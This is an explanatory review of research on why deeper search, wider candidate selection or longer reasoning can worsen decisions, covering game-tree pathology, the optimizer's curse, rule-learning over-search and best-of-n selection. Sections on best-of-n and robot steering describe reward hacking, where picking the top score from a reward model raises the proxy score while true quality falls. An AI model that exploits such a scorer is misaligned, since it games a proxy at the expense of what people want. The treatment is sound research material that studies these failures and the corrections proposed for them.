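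An obvious way to evaluate a position is to count the 1s that remain. With this method, deeper search tended to help in games of up to seven moves. In longer games, it increasingly led to worse choices unless the search came close to the end of the game. This happened even though the count becomes much more accurate towards the end, which should favour deeper search.

In *Pathology on Game Trees Revisited, and an Alternative to Minimaxing* (Nau, 1983), players could cut the board into more than two pieces, which gave them more moves. Nau also tested a version with the same rules but a different way of filling the board. He gave every possible move a random value of +1 or −1, and put a 1 in a square only if the moves leading to it had a positive total. Positions that shared most of their history therefore tended to have similar values.

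The table shows how often minimax chose correctly seven moves from the end, in simulations of 3,200 games each. Nau counted only positions with both a winning and a losing move, so guessing would score 50%.

| Lookahead depth | Random squares, 2 moves | Random squares, 5 moves | Related squares, 5 moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.2% | 59.4% | 96.9% |
| 2 | 76.9% | 56.6% | 99.2% |
| 3 | 77.7% | 55.9% | 99.2% |
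| 4 | 79.7% | 55.5% | 99.6% |
| 5 | 81.1% | 53.8% | 99.8% |
| 6 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

With random squares, deeper search helped when there were two moves and hurt when there were five. With related squares, it helped even when there were five. The comparison isn't perfect, because counting 1s was also far more accurate from the start with related squares.

Nau also proved that, for a certain class of evaluation functions and with enough moves per position, deeper search makes it increasingly likely that every move gets the same score. When that happens, the program has to choose at random. Neither version of the game meets all the theorem's conditions, but the version with random squares comes closer.

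### Why chess programs usually escape

In chess, two positions one move apart have nearly all their pieces in the same places, so an evaluation function that scores one wrongly will probably make the same error on the other. The program can still choose correctly between them, because a shared error doesn't change which one scores higher. Zuckerman and colleagues describe a study of king-and-rook versus king endgames in which deeper search could make the scores less accurate but the choice of move better.

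Luštrek built this similarity into a model where positions have numerical values instead of being won or lost. Each position's value is close to that of the position before it, and the evaluation function adds random noise. Deeper search reduced the number of wrong moves under nearly all the settings he tried. He then checked the main assumption on 450,000 positions examined by the chess program Crafty. Its scores clustered around the score of the preceding position, roughly as the model assumes.

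In *Pathology in heuristic search*, a summary of his doctoral thesis, Luštrek argues that similar positions aren't essential for deeper search to help. If a game is balanced now, the positions a move or two away will be nearly balanced, so a small error can make a won position look lost. Many moves later, one side is often far ahead, and an error of the same size is less likely to do this. The earlier calculation assumed that the evaluation function mislabels 10% of positions at every depth. In Luštrek's numerical model, this percentage falls with depth by enough to outweigh the growth of errors as evaluations are passed back to the current position.

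Taking the higher of two numerical scores can also reduce noise. Suppose two positions are really worth 0 and 1, and each score has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. The higher score averages about 1.2, which is above the better position's true value of 1, but its root-mean-square error is about 0.89, less than that of either score alone. The error is smaller because when the better position's score is much too low, the other score often replaces it. The upward bias matters less than it would in a single choice, because the search takes the lower score at the opponent's levels, which brings scores back down.

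This benefit depends on the evaluation function having enough distinct scores. Each level of minimax discards extreme scores, so if the function can return only a few different ones, soon only two remain and the search behaves like the won-or-lost calculation. This happens sooner when there are more moves per position, because each level then discards a larger share of the scores.

In *When is it better not to look ahead?* (2010), Nau, Luštrek and colleagues combined these explanations in one set of simulations. Lookahead pathology was more common and more severe when nearby positions had less similar values, when the evaluation function could return fewer distinct scores, and when each position offered more moves.

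### Is the pathology only an artefact of the models?

Some researchers doubted that pathology mattered outside invented games. In *Minimaxing Theory and Practice* (*AI Magazine*, 1988), Kaindl argued that it results from unrealistic assumptions and doesn't occur in practice. He pointed out that if one chess player has twice as much material as the other, it would be absurd to treat the positions that follow as randomly won or lost.

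His best evidence was a tournament that Ken Thompson ran between versions of the chess program Belle. The versions used the same evaluation function but searched to different depths, from three to eight, and continued further through some captures. Each extra level of depth raised a version's Elo rating, the standard measure of chess strength, by about 250 points, and the depth-eight version beat the depth-seven version 16½ to 3½.

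Kaindl thought the similarity of nearby positions was too weak an explanation for such large gains from deeper search. Chess programs score positions mainly by counting pieces, which works well in quiet positions but badly in the middle of an exchange. If a queen captures a defended pawn, a search of depth one stops there and counts the pawn as won, while a search of depth two includes the recapture that loses the queen. Kaindl proposed a model based on this difference in accuracy between quiet positions and exchanges, but couldn't prove that the difference produced the gains seen in practice.

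Experiments that Nau and colleagues published in 2010 show that he went too far. Zuckerman and colleagues report that, in these experiments, deeper search helped overall in two chess endgames but was harmful in 5.5% to 9.2% of positions. It was harmful in 19.7% of positions in the 8-puzzle, where a player slides numbered tiles around a small grid. The clearest exception was kalah, a board game in which players move seeds between pits. Kaindl had named it as a game where deeper search seemed to bring large benefits, but when there were enough moves per position, deeper search consistently made play worse throughout the game.

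But Nau and colleagues had modified kalah to make the experiments easier, and their results for chess fit Kaindl's explanation better than they fit the early models. Both sides were partly right, since chess programs benefit greatly from depth but in some positions still choose a worse move when they search one level deeper.

### Letting the program ignore a deeper search

In *Error Minimizing Minimax*, Wilson, Parker and Nau (2009) trace the harm to positions where every move loses. In the earlier calculation, the first extra level of search made only these positions harder to judge. Any game that either player can win contains such positions, so deeper search probably does some harm even in games where it usually helps.

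Their method, error-minimizing minimax, compares two error rates at every position: that of the score from the deeper search and that of scoring the position directly. If the direct score is more reliable, the program ignores the deeper search, an option that Good's argument requires. In one small example, this reduces the chance of misjudging the current position from 17.3% to 9.1%.

Wilson and colleagues tested the method on 10,000 of Pearl's board-splitting games, using an artificial evaluation function with a 10% error rate. Of the three methods tested, it was the only one whose choices did not get worse with deeper search. Zuckerman and colleagues later found a version of kalah in which the method did better than ordinary minimax at every depth.

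The method has drawbacks for a game like chess. It assumes that errors are independent and occur at a known rate. Wilson and colleagues also saw no way to combine it with alpha-beta pruning, a shortcut that lets minimax skip moves that can't affect its choice. The method therefore searches less deeply in the same amount of time, which is a serious handicap wherever depth helps.

### Finding a path through a game map

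Lookahead pathology can occur without an opponent. In a strategy game, the computer may have to guide dozens of soldiers across a map within a few milliseconds, which is too little time to plan every route in full. It can instead search a few squares ahead of each soldier, move the soldier towards the most promising square, and repeat.

*Thinking Too Much* (Luštrek and Bulitko, 2008) tested a method called Learning Real-Time Search, with lookahead depths from 1 to 10, on 1,000 problems using five maps from a commercial role-playing game. The shortest route from start to goal in each problem was 90 to 100 squares long. At depth *d*, the agent examines every square up to *d* moves away. For each square at the edge of this area, it adds the distance to that square and the estimated distance from that square to the goal. It goes to the square with the lowest total and searches again only when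 it arrives.

At first, the agent estimates distances as if there were no obstacles, so its estimates are never too high. When a search shows that an estimate was too low, the agent raises it. Without this learning, it could become trapped behind a wall, repeatedly returning to a square that looks close to the goal.

Luštrek and Bulitko compared each search depth with the next, giving nine comparisons per problem. The route became longer at least once in 92.8% of problems, and the proportion of wrong moves rose at least once in 93.7%.

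A problem counts toward these figures even if depth 6 produced a slightly longer route than depth 5 and depth 10 produced the best of all, so the figures don't mean that looking further ahead was harmful nine times out of ten. If depth made no difference and the lengths varied at random, the route would become longer in about 4.5 of the nine comparisons, and practically every problem would count. The actual average was about 2.4, so in a typical problem most increases in depth did not lengthen the route. The count also ignores how much longer the routes became, so it is weak evidence of whether deeper lookahead was better or worse on average, which is the test for harm used earlier.

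Another puzzle is that very few individual squares were pathological. When Luštrek and Bulitko placed the agent on every square of the map in turn, without any learning, it chose correctly at one depth and incorrectly at the next on only 3.9% of squares. Part of the gap between this rate and the rate for whole problems comes from comparing single squares with problems that involve many. A typical problem involved visits to 485 squares. When they picked 485 squares at random for each problem and averaged the errors, 16.9% of problems showed some pathology. Using the squares that the agent had actually visited raised the figure only to 23.2%, so the agent wasn't simply wandering into unusually difficult places.

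They then changed the agent or the way they measured its errors, to see what else might account for the gap.

| Version tested | Problems in which errors rose at least once |
|---|---|
| Original agent | 93.7% |
| Same agent, errors measured without learning | 70.4% |
| Agent that searches after every move | 34.7% |
| Agent that overestimates distances | 86.1% |

Learning helps shallow searches more than deep ones. An agent that looks only a square or two ahead keeps returning to places it has already visited, where it has corrected its estimates. These corrections make its choices nearly as good as those of an agent that looks further, so the shallower search can more easily pick better moves. When Luštrek and Bulitko measured errors using the uncorrected estimates, the share of pathological problems fell to 70.4%.

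The amount of search per move had a larger effect. On open ground, the agent examines 9 squares at depth 1 and 441 at depth 10, 49 times as many. But at depth 10 it commits to ten moves after each search, so it examines only about five times as many squares per move. When it searched after every move, the share of pathological problems fell to 34.7%, and its routes at depths greater than 1 were 1.5 to 2.6 times shorter. Much of the pathology therefore came from acting too long on an old plan. Searching after every move took more computation, since the agent examined up to 4.5 times as many squares per problem.

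Optimistic estimates may also contribute. The more squares a search examines, the more likely the agent is to pick one that seems close to the goal only because its estimate is especially low. To test this, Luštrek and Bulitko gave the agent estimates that were too high by exactly as much as the usual ones were too low. The share of pathological problems fell only slightly, to 86.1%, but the agent's routes were 3.8 to 7.2 times shorter.

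This evidence is mixed. The share of problems in which the route became longer in at least four of the nine comparisons rose from 18% to 55%, although some of these routes may have become only slightly longer, since they were now nearly as short as possible. The test also doesn't offer a practical remedy, because producing such estimates requires knowing the true distances.

### Monte Carlo tree search

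Monte Carlo tree search became well known through programs for the board game Go. It builds its tree one position at a time and, unlike minimax, judges a move by an average of the results below it. Its most common version is UCT, which appeared earlier in the experiment with the rover. On each round, UCT starts at the current position and works down the tree. At each step it follows the move with the highest value of

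Q + c × √( ln n / m )

where Q is the move's average result so far for the player making it, n is the number of visits to the current position, and m is the number of visits to the position the move leads to. The second part favours moves that UCT has neglected, and the constant c determines how strongly. When UCT reaches a new position, it estimates its value, adds it to the tree, and updates the average for every position on the way. Once it has used up its budget, it plays the move with the highest average.

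Given unlimited time, UCT finds the best move, because it eventually spends most of its visits on good moves, so its averages reflect good play. *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Nguyen and Ramanujan, 2022) examines whether a larger but still limited budget can make its choices worse.

Critical win-loss games are an invented family of games in which every position is winning for one player or the other. A player in a winning position always has at least one move that keeps the win. Each of the other moves loses it with a fixed probability, called the critical rate. At a critical rate of 0, every move keeps the win, and at 1, only one does.

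Their theorem applies to games with a critical rate of 1. It shows that UCT with a budget of N positions can make worse choices as it searches more, even with a perfect evaluation function, if

c ≥ √( N³ / (2 ln N) )

The cause is the averaging. When c is this large, UCT explores the tree almost evenly instead of concentrating on good moves. Suppose there are two moves per position. Right after the program's winning move, 100% of positions are won for it, and right after the losing move, none are. One level further down, the figures are 100% and 50%, then 50% and 25%, then 75% and 62.5%. The gap halves at each level and is only about 0.1 percentage points after ten. Most positions in an evenly explored tree are near the bottom, so the averages for the two moves are almost equal. A program that looked one move ahead with the same perfect evaluation function would never choose wrongly.

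The theorem requires c to be about 330 for a budget of 100 positions and about 233,000 for a budget of 10,000, whereas the formula on which UCT is based uses about 1.4. The theorem therefore shows that harm is possible but has little bearing on UCT as people normally use it.

In their experiments, Nguyen and Ramanujan generated 500 games of up to 50 moves for each combination of settings and ran UCT for between 10 and 100,000 rounds. They made the evaluation errors realistic by drawing scores from the distributions that the chess program Stockfish produces for winning and losing positions. With a critical rate of 1, more rounds led to worse choices at every value of c they tried, including values far below the theorem's threshold. With a rate of 0.9, this happened mainly when there were many moves per position and c was high. With a rate of 0.5, the effect almost disappeared.

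Minimax also got worse with depth in these games, particularly at critical rates of 0.7 or more. But UCT showed few signs of pathology in Pearl's original board-splitting games, which had to be small enough to fit in the computer's memory. So a game where deeper search hurts one algorithm may not cause the same problem for another.

Nguyen and Ramanujan used deep Stockfish searches to decide which side was winning in a sample of chess positions, and estimated that between 40% and 50% of them had critical rates above 0.9. That doesn't mean UCT would play chess worse with more time. Their artificial games have the same critical rate throughout, while in chess it varies from one position to the next. They also draw each position's score independently, whereas a chess program tends to make similar errors about similar positions. They leave open whether UCT gets worse with more time in any real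 game, and advise anyone using it to plot the quality of its choices against its search budget before giving it more time.

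## How can examining more candidates lead to a worse pick?

A program can search more widely as well as more deeply. It might test a million possible rules against a set of records, or write a hundred answers to a question and submit the one that scores highest. Real scores contain errors, so the top scorer among many candidates may rank first because of luck or a flaw in the scoring. Researchers call this over-searching. With perfect scores, extra candidates could never do harm, because a new one would replace the current favourite only if it was better.

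### Why the winner tends to disappoint

Suppose a company estimates the profit from several projects and picks the one with the highest estimate. Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The Optimizer's Curse* that even if each estimate is right on average, the company should expect the project it picks to earn less than estimated.

*Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) gives a short proof. Let k be the project that the company picks and m the project that is really best. Write μ for a project's true value and V for its estimate. Then

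μₖ − Vₖ ≤ μₘ − Vₘ

because k's estimate is at least as high as m's, and its true value is no higher. Now imagine the analysts repeating their work many times. The right side averages zero, since m is the same project every time and its estimate is unbiased. The left side must therefore average zero or less. It averages less than zero if the company has any chance of picking the wrong project.

If three projects have the same true value and their estimates have independent, normally distributed errors, the highest estimate is too high by 0.85 standard deviations on average. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* reports that this rises to about two standard deviations with 30 projects.

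The optimizer's curse is weaker when one project is clearly better than the rest, but it weakens less than Smith and Winkler first reported. *Correction to: The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) replaced the original figures after a reader found an error in the simulation. With three projects whose true values are one standard deviation apart, the expected disappointment is 0.54 standard deviations, up from 0.22 in the original paper. The company in that example picks the best project 73% of the time.

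### Disappointment is not decline

When the company chooses from 30 equally good projects instead of 3, its average disappointment more than doubles, but it earns exactly as much as before. The optimizer's curse concerns the gap between the estimate and the outcome, which can widen without the outcome getting worse.

Adding candidates often widens the gap and also improves the outcome. Suppose the candidates' true values follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and each score is the true value plus an independent error from the same distribution.

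| Candidates | Average score of the top scorer | Its average true value | Average disappointment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.09 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.77 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 2.29 |

Half of the top scorer's advantage is real, because true differences account for half of the variation in scores. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) derives this split from the breeder's equation, which predicts how much of the selected parents' advantage their offspring will inherit. Larger errors would shrink the real share but never to zero, so more candidates would still lead to a better pick.

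In this case, someone who takes the scores at face value chooses as well as someone who discounts them, because discounting halves every score and leaves the same candidate on top. The agent choosing between A and B in the first section needed to discount because only B's value was in doubt.

An inflated score can still do damage if it feeds into another decision. The company may have picked its best project but borrowed too much to pay for it, or gone ahead when no project was worth doing. Something similar happens in Q-learning, a method in which programs learn the value of actions through trial and error. It updates its estimate for each action using the highest estimate among the actions that could come next, so overestimates tend to spread.

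*Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* describes a way to avoid this. The company can make two independent estimates of each project, then use one set to choose a project and the other to budget for it. The second estimate of the chosen project is unbiased because its errors didn't influence the choice. However, the company chooses with only part of its information. Double Q-learning applies the same idea and learned faster than ordinary Q-learning in its inventor's experiments.

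### When the highest scores are a bad sign

If all the candidates come from the same source, adding more helps as long as a higher score means a higher expected value. It can do harm when the candidates with the very highest scores are worse than those with slightly lower scores.

In this example, 99% of candidates are sound. Their true values follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and they are scored exactly right. The other 1% are flawed candidates, each worth −5 but scored above every sound one. The third column of the table gives the average value of the highest-scoring candidate. The last column gives the same average when the mis-scored 1% are instead worth 0 on average, like the rest, as they would be if the scorer occasionally made a huge error at random.

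| Candidates | Chance that at least one is mis-scored | Top scorer's value if these are worth −5 | Top scorer's value if these are worth 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | −0.05 | 0.00 |
| 10 | 10% | 0.91 | 1.39 |
| 100 | 63% | −2.25 | 0.92 |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | −5.00 | 0.00 |

With flawed candidates worth −5, the best number to examine is eight, which gives a pick worth 0.93 on average. Beyond about 36, the top scorer is worth less on average than a candidate picked at random. Rare random errors also eventually cancel the benefit of a wide search, but they can't make the pick worse than a random one. That can happen only if the scoring errors favour bad candidates.

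The same distinction applies to errors that vary smoothly in size. If very large errors are much more common than very large true values, the errors are said to have heavier tails. The highest scores then come mostly from errors, and as more candidates are examined, the top scorer's average true value falls back towards that of a random candidate.

A scorer like the one in the example would pass most accuracy tests. Someone who checked 50 random candidates would find nothing wrong six times in ten. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a more extreme case, in which a model predicts the effects of different treatments. The model is accurate on average, its data come from a randomised experiment, and its developers use separate data to choose and to evaluate. Yet the treatment it recommends has none of the predicted benefit. The model is accurate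 where it has plenty of data, but the search for the best treatment leads to a region where it has little. Evaluating on separate data doesn't help, because both estimates depend on the same wrong assumption about that region.

### When some candidates are noisier than others

Widening a search from a few well-understood options to many uncertain ones can also lead to a worse pick. A commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* imagined ten boxes of gold coins. One has an accurate label that reads 50. The other nine each hold 45 coins, but each is labelled 45 plus the difference between two rolls of a 20-sided die. The highest of these nine labels reads 60, so anyone who trusts the labels picks that box and gets five fewer coins than the first box holds.

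Adding more of these boxes makes the loss more likely. The label on a single noisy box exceeds 50 about 26% of the time, and a person who trusts the labels ends up with 48.7 coins on average. With nine noisy boxes, at least one label exceeds 50 about 94% of the time, and that person's average falls to 45.3 coins. A person who knew how the labels were made, and that such boxes usually hold about 45 coins, would keep the first box.

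A program can face the same problem when it tries to improve itself by repeatedly proposing changes to its own instructions, testing each one, and keeping those that improve the measured result. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* considers a change that lowers true performance by an amount d, tested with a normally distributed error whose standard deviation is also d. Such a change passes about 16% of the time, and when it does, the test overstates its effect by an average of 1.53d. If every proposal were like this, each would lower performance by an average of 0.16d, so the program would do best to propose nothing.

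### Rules that fit by luck

The term over-searching comes from research on rule learning, in which a program looks for rules such as "if a mushroom smells foul, it is poisonous". A greedy learner starts with no conditions and repeatedly adds the one that most improves the rule's score on the training examples. Beam search keeps several of the best partial rules at each step. Exhaustive search considers every possible rule.

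In *Oversearching and Layered Search in Empirical Learning*, Quinlan and Cameron-Jones (1995) found that on many real-world datasets, wider searches produced rules that fitted the training examples better but predicted new cases worse. They proposed layered search, which begins with a greedy search and widens it in stages until a stopping criterion is met. The rules it produced were often more accurate than those from either a greedy search or a moderately wide beam search.

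*A heuristic covering algorithm has higher predictive accuracy than learning all rules* (Webb, 1996) summarises their explanation that a larger set of possible rules is more likely to contain some that fit the training examples by luck. Suppose half of all mushrooms are poisonous. A meaningless rule that applies to five mushrooms will classify all five correctly one time in 32. A learner that examines ten such rules has a 27% chance of finding one that gets all five right, and a learner that examines a thousand is practically certain to. If it ranks rules by the percentage they get right, it will place the lucky rule above a useful one that gets 18 out of 20.

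A scoring formula can allow for this. The Laplace score adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to each rule's record, which gives the fluke 6/7, or 85.7%, and the useful rule 19/22, or 86.4%. But a meaningless rule that gets six out of six would still win. A stronger correction called the m-estimate can add the equivalent of 22 imaginary examples. A fluke then needs 14 correct answers in a row to win, which happens about once in 16,000 tries. But even a fluke that rare can turn up when there are enough rules, and one of Webb's datasets, with 106 examples, has about 7 × 10³⁹ possible rules for each class. *Why Is Rule Learning Optimistic and How to Correct It* finds that the m-estimate only partly solves the problem, and proposes a correction that accounts for how many rules the learner has compared.

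Webb's experiment compared two learners on 16 datasets. One built up a small set of rules, and the other, in effect, used every possible rule and let the best-supported one decide each case. Five of the datasets had more than 10¹⁵ possible rules. The learner with the small set was more accurate on four of these, and both were perfect on the fifth. On the other eleven datasets, the learner that used every rule did better on six and worse on three. Webb offers over-searching as one possible explanation for this pattern.

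The risk of over-searching depends on how many candidates there are relative to the amount and quality of the evidence, much as the best planning horizon depended on how many trips the taxi driver had recorded. The fifth large dataset, which describes mushrooms, has about 10¹⁷ possible rules, but its 8,124 examples separate edible from poisonous mushrooms very clearly, so misleading rules are unlikely to look good. A dataset about contact lenses has only 108 possible rules, but it also has just 24 examples, and considering all the rules lowered accuracy from 81% to 66%.

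Quinlan and Cameron-Jones used only one scoring rule, and their widest search was a beam search of width 512. Janssen and Fürnkranz (2008), in *A Re-Evaluation of the Over-Searching Phenomenon in Inductive Rule Learning*, tried nine scoring rules on 22 datasets, with searches from greedy to exhaustive. Wider search consistently improved accuracy under some scoring rules, including the simple percentage correct, and lowered it under several of the more complex ones.

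However, the changes were small. Average accuracy moved by less than two percentage points in the two clearest examples, one an improvement and the other a decline. The scoring rule that got worse with wider search still stayed above 80%, while the one that improved never reached 79%, so a scoring rule that benefits from wider search isn't necessarily a better one to use.

Janssen and Fürnkranz noticed that the scoring functions that gained from wider search were typically those that did badly in greedy search. They suggest that a greedy learner needs its score both to measure how good a rule is now and to predict how good it could become with more conditions. An exhaustive search needs only the measurement. A score tuned for greedy search may therefore be the wrong one for choosing among all possible rules, in which case the decline would be due partly to the score and only partly to luck.

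### Translations that vanish

Machine translation programs in the late 2010s built a sentence word by word and used beam search to keep the most probable partial translations at each step. In 2017, Philipp Koehn and Rebecca Knowles reported that widening the beam, which keeps more partial translations, improved the output up to a point and then made it worse. Two years later, Felix Stahlberg and Bill Byrne used an exact search and found that the most probable translation under the program's model was often empty.

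This happens because these models score a sentence by multiplying the probabilities of its words, so every extra word lowers the score. If a good 20-word translation has an average probability of 0.7 per word, its score is about 0.0008. A translation that ends immediately beats it even if the model gives that ending a probability of only 0.001. A narrow beam misses this empty translation because it drops such an unlikely ending at the first step in favour of more probable opening words. Collecting more evidence about the score wouldn't have helped, because the model did rate the empty translation highest and the narrow search had only hidden that fault.

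### Choosing the best of many answers

In best-of-n selection, a language model writes n answers to the same question, and a program scores each answer and submits the highest-scoring one. The scorer is often a reward model, which developers train to predict how people would rate an answer. Its rating is a proxy score, a measurable stand-in for what people want. When selection raises the proxy score but lowers true quality, researchers call it reward hacking.

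In 2022, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton showed that true quality can rise and then fall as selection by a learned reward model becomes stronger. They measured "true" quality with a second reward model that stood in for human judgement. This made it affordable to measure the whole curve, but it means they were comparing one learned scorer with another.

Questions with a definite right answer avoid that problem. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) models best-of-n as a comparison between the highest-scoring correct answer and the highest-scoring wrong one. With few answers, the type with the higher average score has the advantage, but as n grows the advantage shifts to the type whose scores vary more, because it produces more extreme scores. If correct answers score higher on average but wrong answers'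 scores vary more, accuracy first rises with n and then falls, eventually towards zero.

For normally distributed scores, Yano and colleagues estimate that the turning point comes at about

n* = exp( (μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²) )

where μ is the average score, σ is the standard deviation, and the subscripts stand for correct and wrong. Suppose correct answers have a standard deviation of 1 and score one point higher on average. If the standard deviation for wrong answers is 1.33, the turning point is at about 100 answers, but if it is 1.25, the turning point is at about 3,000. A small change in the spread therefore makes a great difference, so nobody should expect to find one safe number of answers for every question. The formula is approximate and unreliable for small n, although it agreed well with the best n in simulated data.

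Yano and colleagues then used a collection of maths and programming problems with 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 pairings of a problem with a language model. They scored the answers with six reward models. Correct answers had higher average scores, and wrong answers often had more varied scores, the combination that leads to a rise and fall in accuracy. As n grew, accuracy sometimes kept rising, sometimes levelled off and sometimes fell. It often improved far more slowly than the chance that at least one answer was correct, so the language model often produced correct answers that the reward model failed to pick.

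In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) present a theorem that, as n grows, true quality either moves in one direction throughout or changes direction exactly once. The theorem is titled "Inevitability of Reward Hacking", but two of the four patterns it allows have no late decline. In one, quality improves throughout, and in the other, it falls first and then improves.

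The theorem is also too general as stated, because it places almost no limits on how true quality relates to the proxy score. For example, answers in the bottom half by score might be bad, those from there to the top 1% good, and those in the top 1% bad again, except for the top 0.01% of all answers, which are good. The chance of submitting a good answer then changes direction twice, from 49% with one candidate to 90% with 10, 38% with 100, 10% with 1,000 and 63% with 10,000. The conclusion holds if expected quality changes direction no more than once as the score rises, which may be a fair assumption about many reward models but needs checking.

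Reward hacking also affects robots. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) examines models that turn camera images and instructions into movements. A separate model scores each candidate movement on its predicted safety and success, and the robot carries out the one with the highest score. As the number of candidates grew, the robot more often chose movements whose scores were too high.

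### Checkers that only accept or reject

Some checkers pass or fail each answer instead of ranking the answers. A program might run a set of tests on each piece of code and submit any that passes. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) points out that such checks are rarely perfect, since tests can miss unusual cases and automatic maths checkers may recognise only some valid answers.

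*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) works out the consequences. Suppose a language model solves a problem correctly 10% of the time, and the checker accepts 90% of correct answers and 5% of wrong ones. For every 1,000 answers, the checker accepts 90 that are correct and 45 that are wrong, so an accepted answer is correct only two-thirds of the time. The program submits a correct answer 51% of the time when the model writes 10 answers and 63% of the time when it writes 20. The rate approaches a ceiling of 67% as the model writes more.

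So with this kind of checker, more answers to a problem are eventually wasteful but don't lower the chance of submitting a correct one. All accepted answers have the same status, so a wrong answer that passes has no advantage over a correct one that passes. Ranking by score can lower that chance, because wrong answers can keep getting higher scores as more answers are added.

Checking each answer more often can do harm, however. A majority vote over several checks removes most of a checker's independent slips. But if a wrong answer is persuasive enough that the checker accepts it 60% of the time, a majority of three checks will accept it 65% of the time, and a majority of nine will accept it 73% of the time. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* shows that when most wrong answers are like this, repeated checking lets more of them through. Whether overall accuracy falls depends on how many more correct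 answers also get through.

A wrong answer may also do more harm than no answer. This matters when developers use accepted answers to train a model further, as in *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026). Suppose a checker accepts every correct solution and 2% of wrong ones. On a problem that the model solves half the time, only 2% of accepted solutions are wrong, but on a problem that it solves one time in a hundred, 66% are. If developers keep generating solutions until one passes, the problems that need the most attempts are mostly hard ones, so solutions accepted after many attempts are the most likely to be wrong. *Mining or Synthesis?* reports that when human experts rechecked accepted solutions, the share of wrong ones rose with the number of attempts needed. Language models doing the same rechecking underestimated the problem.

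### What corrections can achieve

Smith and Winkler recommended shrinkage, the kind of discounting the careful agent used to choose between A and B. If the chooser's prior beliefs are right, the average disappointment is zero, and the chosen candidate is on average at least as good as the one with the highest raw score. Neither result is guaranteed if those beliefs are wrong.

Correcting the winner's inflated score often improves the estimate without improving the choice. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) considers public leaderboards, where developers compare language models by their scores on a set of tasks. In one example, two models with true success rates of 50% and 50.5% each attempt 500 tasks. The correction makes the winner's score less inflated, but the better model still comes out ahead only about 56% of the time. If the rates were 50% and 60%, the better model would almost always win without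 any correction. In *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, Mudd and colleagues (2026) report less biased estimates and more reliable margins of error in simulations and in data from Meta, Facebook's parent company, but these results don't measure whether anyone made a better choice.

Shrinkage can improve the choice itself when some scores are less reliable than others, as with the boxes of coins. But shrinking every score by the same proportion doesn't help in the example with 1% flawed candidates, because the flawed ones still rank highest. To avoid them, the chooser would have to know that extremely high scores are suspicious.

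One remedy, called pessimism, is to penalise candidates whose scores are hard to trust. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) trains a second network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical answers. If the prediction for a new answer is poor, the answer is probably unlike those in the training data, so the program subtracts a penalty from its score. In the experiments, as the number of candidates grew, true quality rose and then fell under ordinary best-of-n but kept improving with the penalty. This approach depends on flawed answers looking unusual. It can't catch an ordinary-looking answer that exploits the reward model, and it may reject an unusual answer that is better.

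Another option is to rely less on the single highest score. In the example with 1% flawed candidates, a chooser who examines 100 and picks at random from the top ten gets an average value of about 1.1. Always taking the top scorer gives −2.25, or 0.93 if the chooser stops at eight candidates, the best number for that method. If no candidate were flawed, however, picking from the top ten would do worse than taking the top scorer, averaging 1.73 instead of 2.51.

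Soft best-of-n does something similar by choosing at random but giving higher-scoring candidates a better chance. The robot study tried four degrees of softness with 75 candidates per decision. No setting gave both the highest number of safely completed tasks and the fewest safety violations under every type of scoring error, and the study describes the benefit as modest.

Users can also stop generating answers before quality falls. Khalaf and colleagues' HedgeTune method finds the best number of candidates or the best degree of softness. It needs examples with both proxy scores and true quality scores, so it works only where someone can measure true quality at least some of the time.

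Yano and colleagues avoid that requirement. Their program fits two overlapping bell curves to the scores of the answers so far and assumes that the curve with the higher average represents correct answers. It stops once it has generated at least 32 answers, the lower curve is wider, and the estimated turning point has passed. They tested it with the reward model most prone to reward hacking. On problems where accuracy would have fallen, the program was more accurate than ordinary best-of-n and generated far fewer answers. Stopping early brought no gain in accuracy on problems where accuracy would have kept rising. The method fails if the reward model gives wrong answers the higher average score.

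## Do language models answer worse when they reason longer?

A language model can use extra computation to write many answers and choose one, or to write a longer chain of thought before a single answer. A longer chain of thought usually helps, especially on hard maths and programming problems. But on some questions, a model that would have answered correctly straight away gets the answer wrong after reasoning.

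The best-known evidence comes from *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025), in which Gema, Hägele and colleagues looked for tasks where models do worse when they reason longer. Inverse scaling means that performance falls as a resource grows, in this case the computation used for reasoning. They tested nine reasoning models from the first half of 2025: three of Anthropic's Claude models, three of OpenAI's o-series models, and three that anyone can download (DeepSeek R1, Qwen3-32B and QwQ-32B).

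### Two ways to compare short and long reasoning

In the controlled design, each model answered the same questions under different instructions about how long to reason. For most models, the prompt included a token budget, such as 1,024 or 4,096, and an instruction in capital letters to use all of it. Gema and colleagues switched reasoning off for a budget of zero. OpenAI's models instead had low, medium and high settings, with no way to switch reasoning off. Models reasoned for longer with larger budgets, but not proportionally.

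In the natural design, the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning but set no budget. Each model answered every question five times. Gema and colleagues ranked the five answers by length, then compared accuracy across the ranks. Every question contributes one answer to each rank, so differences in accuracy between ranks can't be due to harder questions producing longer reasoning.

Only the controlled design is an experiment on reasoning length. If accuracy falls when the budget rises, either the new instruction caused the fall or it happened by chance. But the instruction may do more than lengthen the reasoning. Telling the model to use thousands of tokens may suggest that the question is difficult, or make the model pad its reasoning with irrelevant ideas.

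Comparing a model's longer and shorter attempts at the same question has a more serious problem, because confusion may cause both longer reasoning and wrong answers. Suppose a model gets confused on one attempt in five. Its confused attempts are always longer than the others and are right half the time, while its other attempts are always right. The longest of five attempts will then be right only 66% of the time, and the shortest almost always, even if shortening the confused attempts would not make them more accurate.

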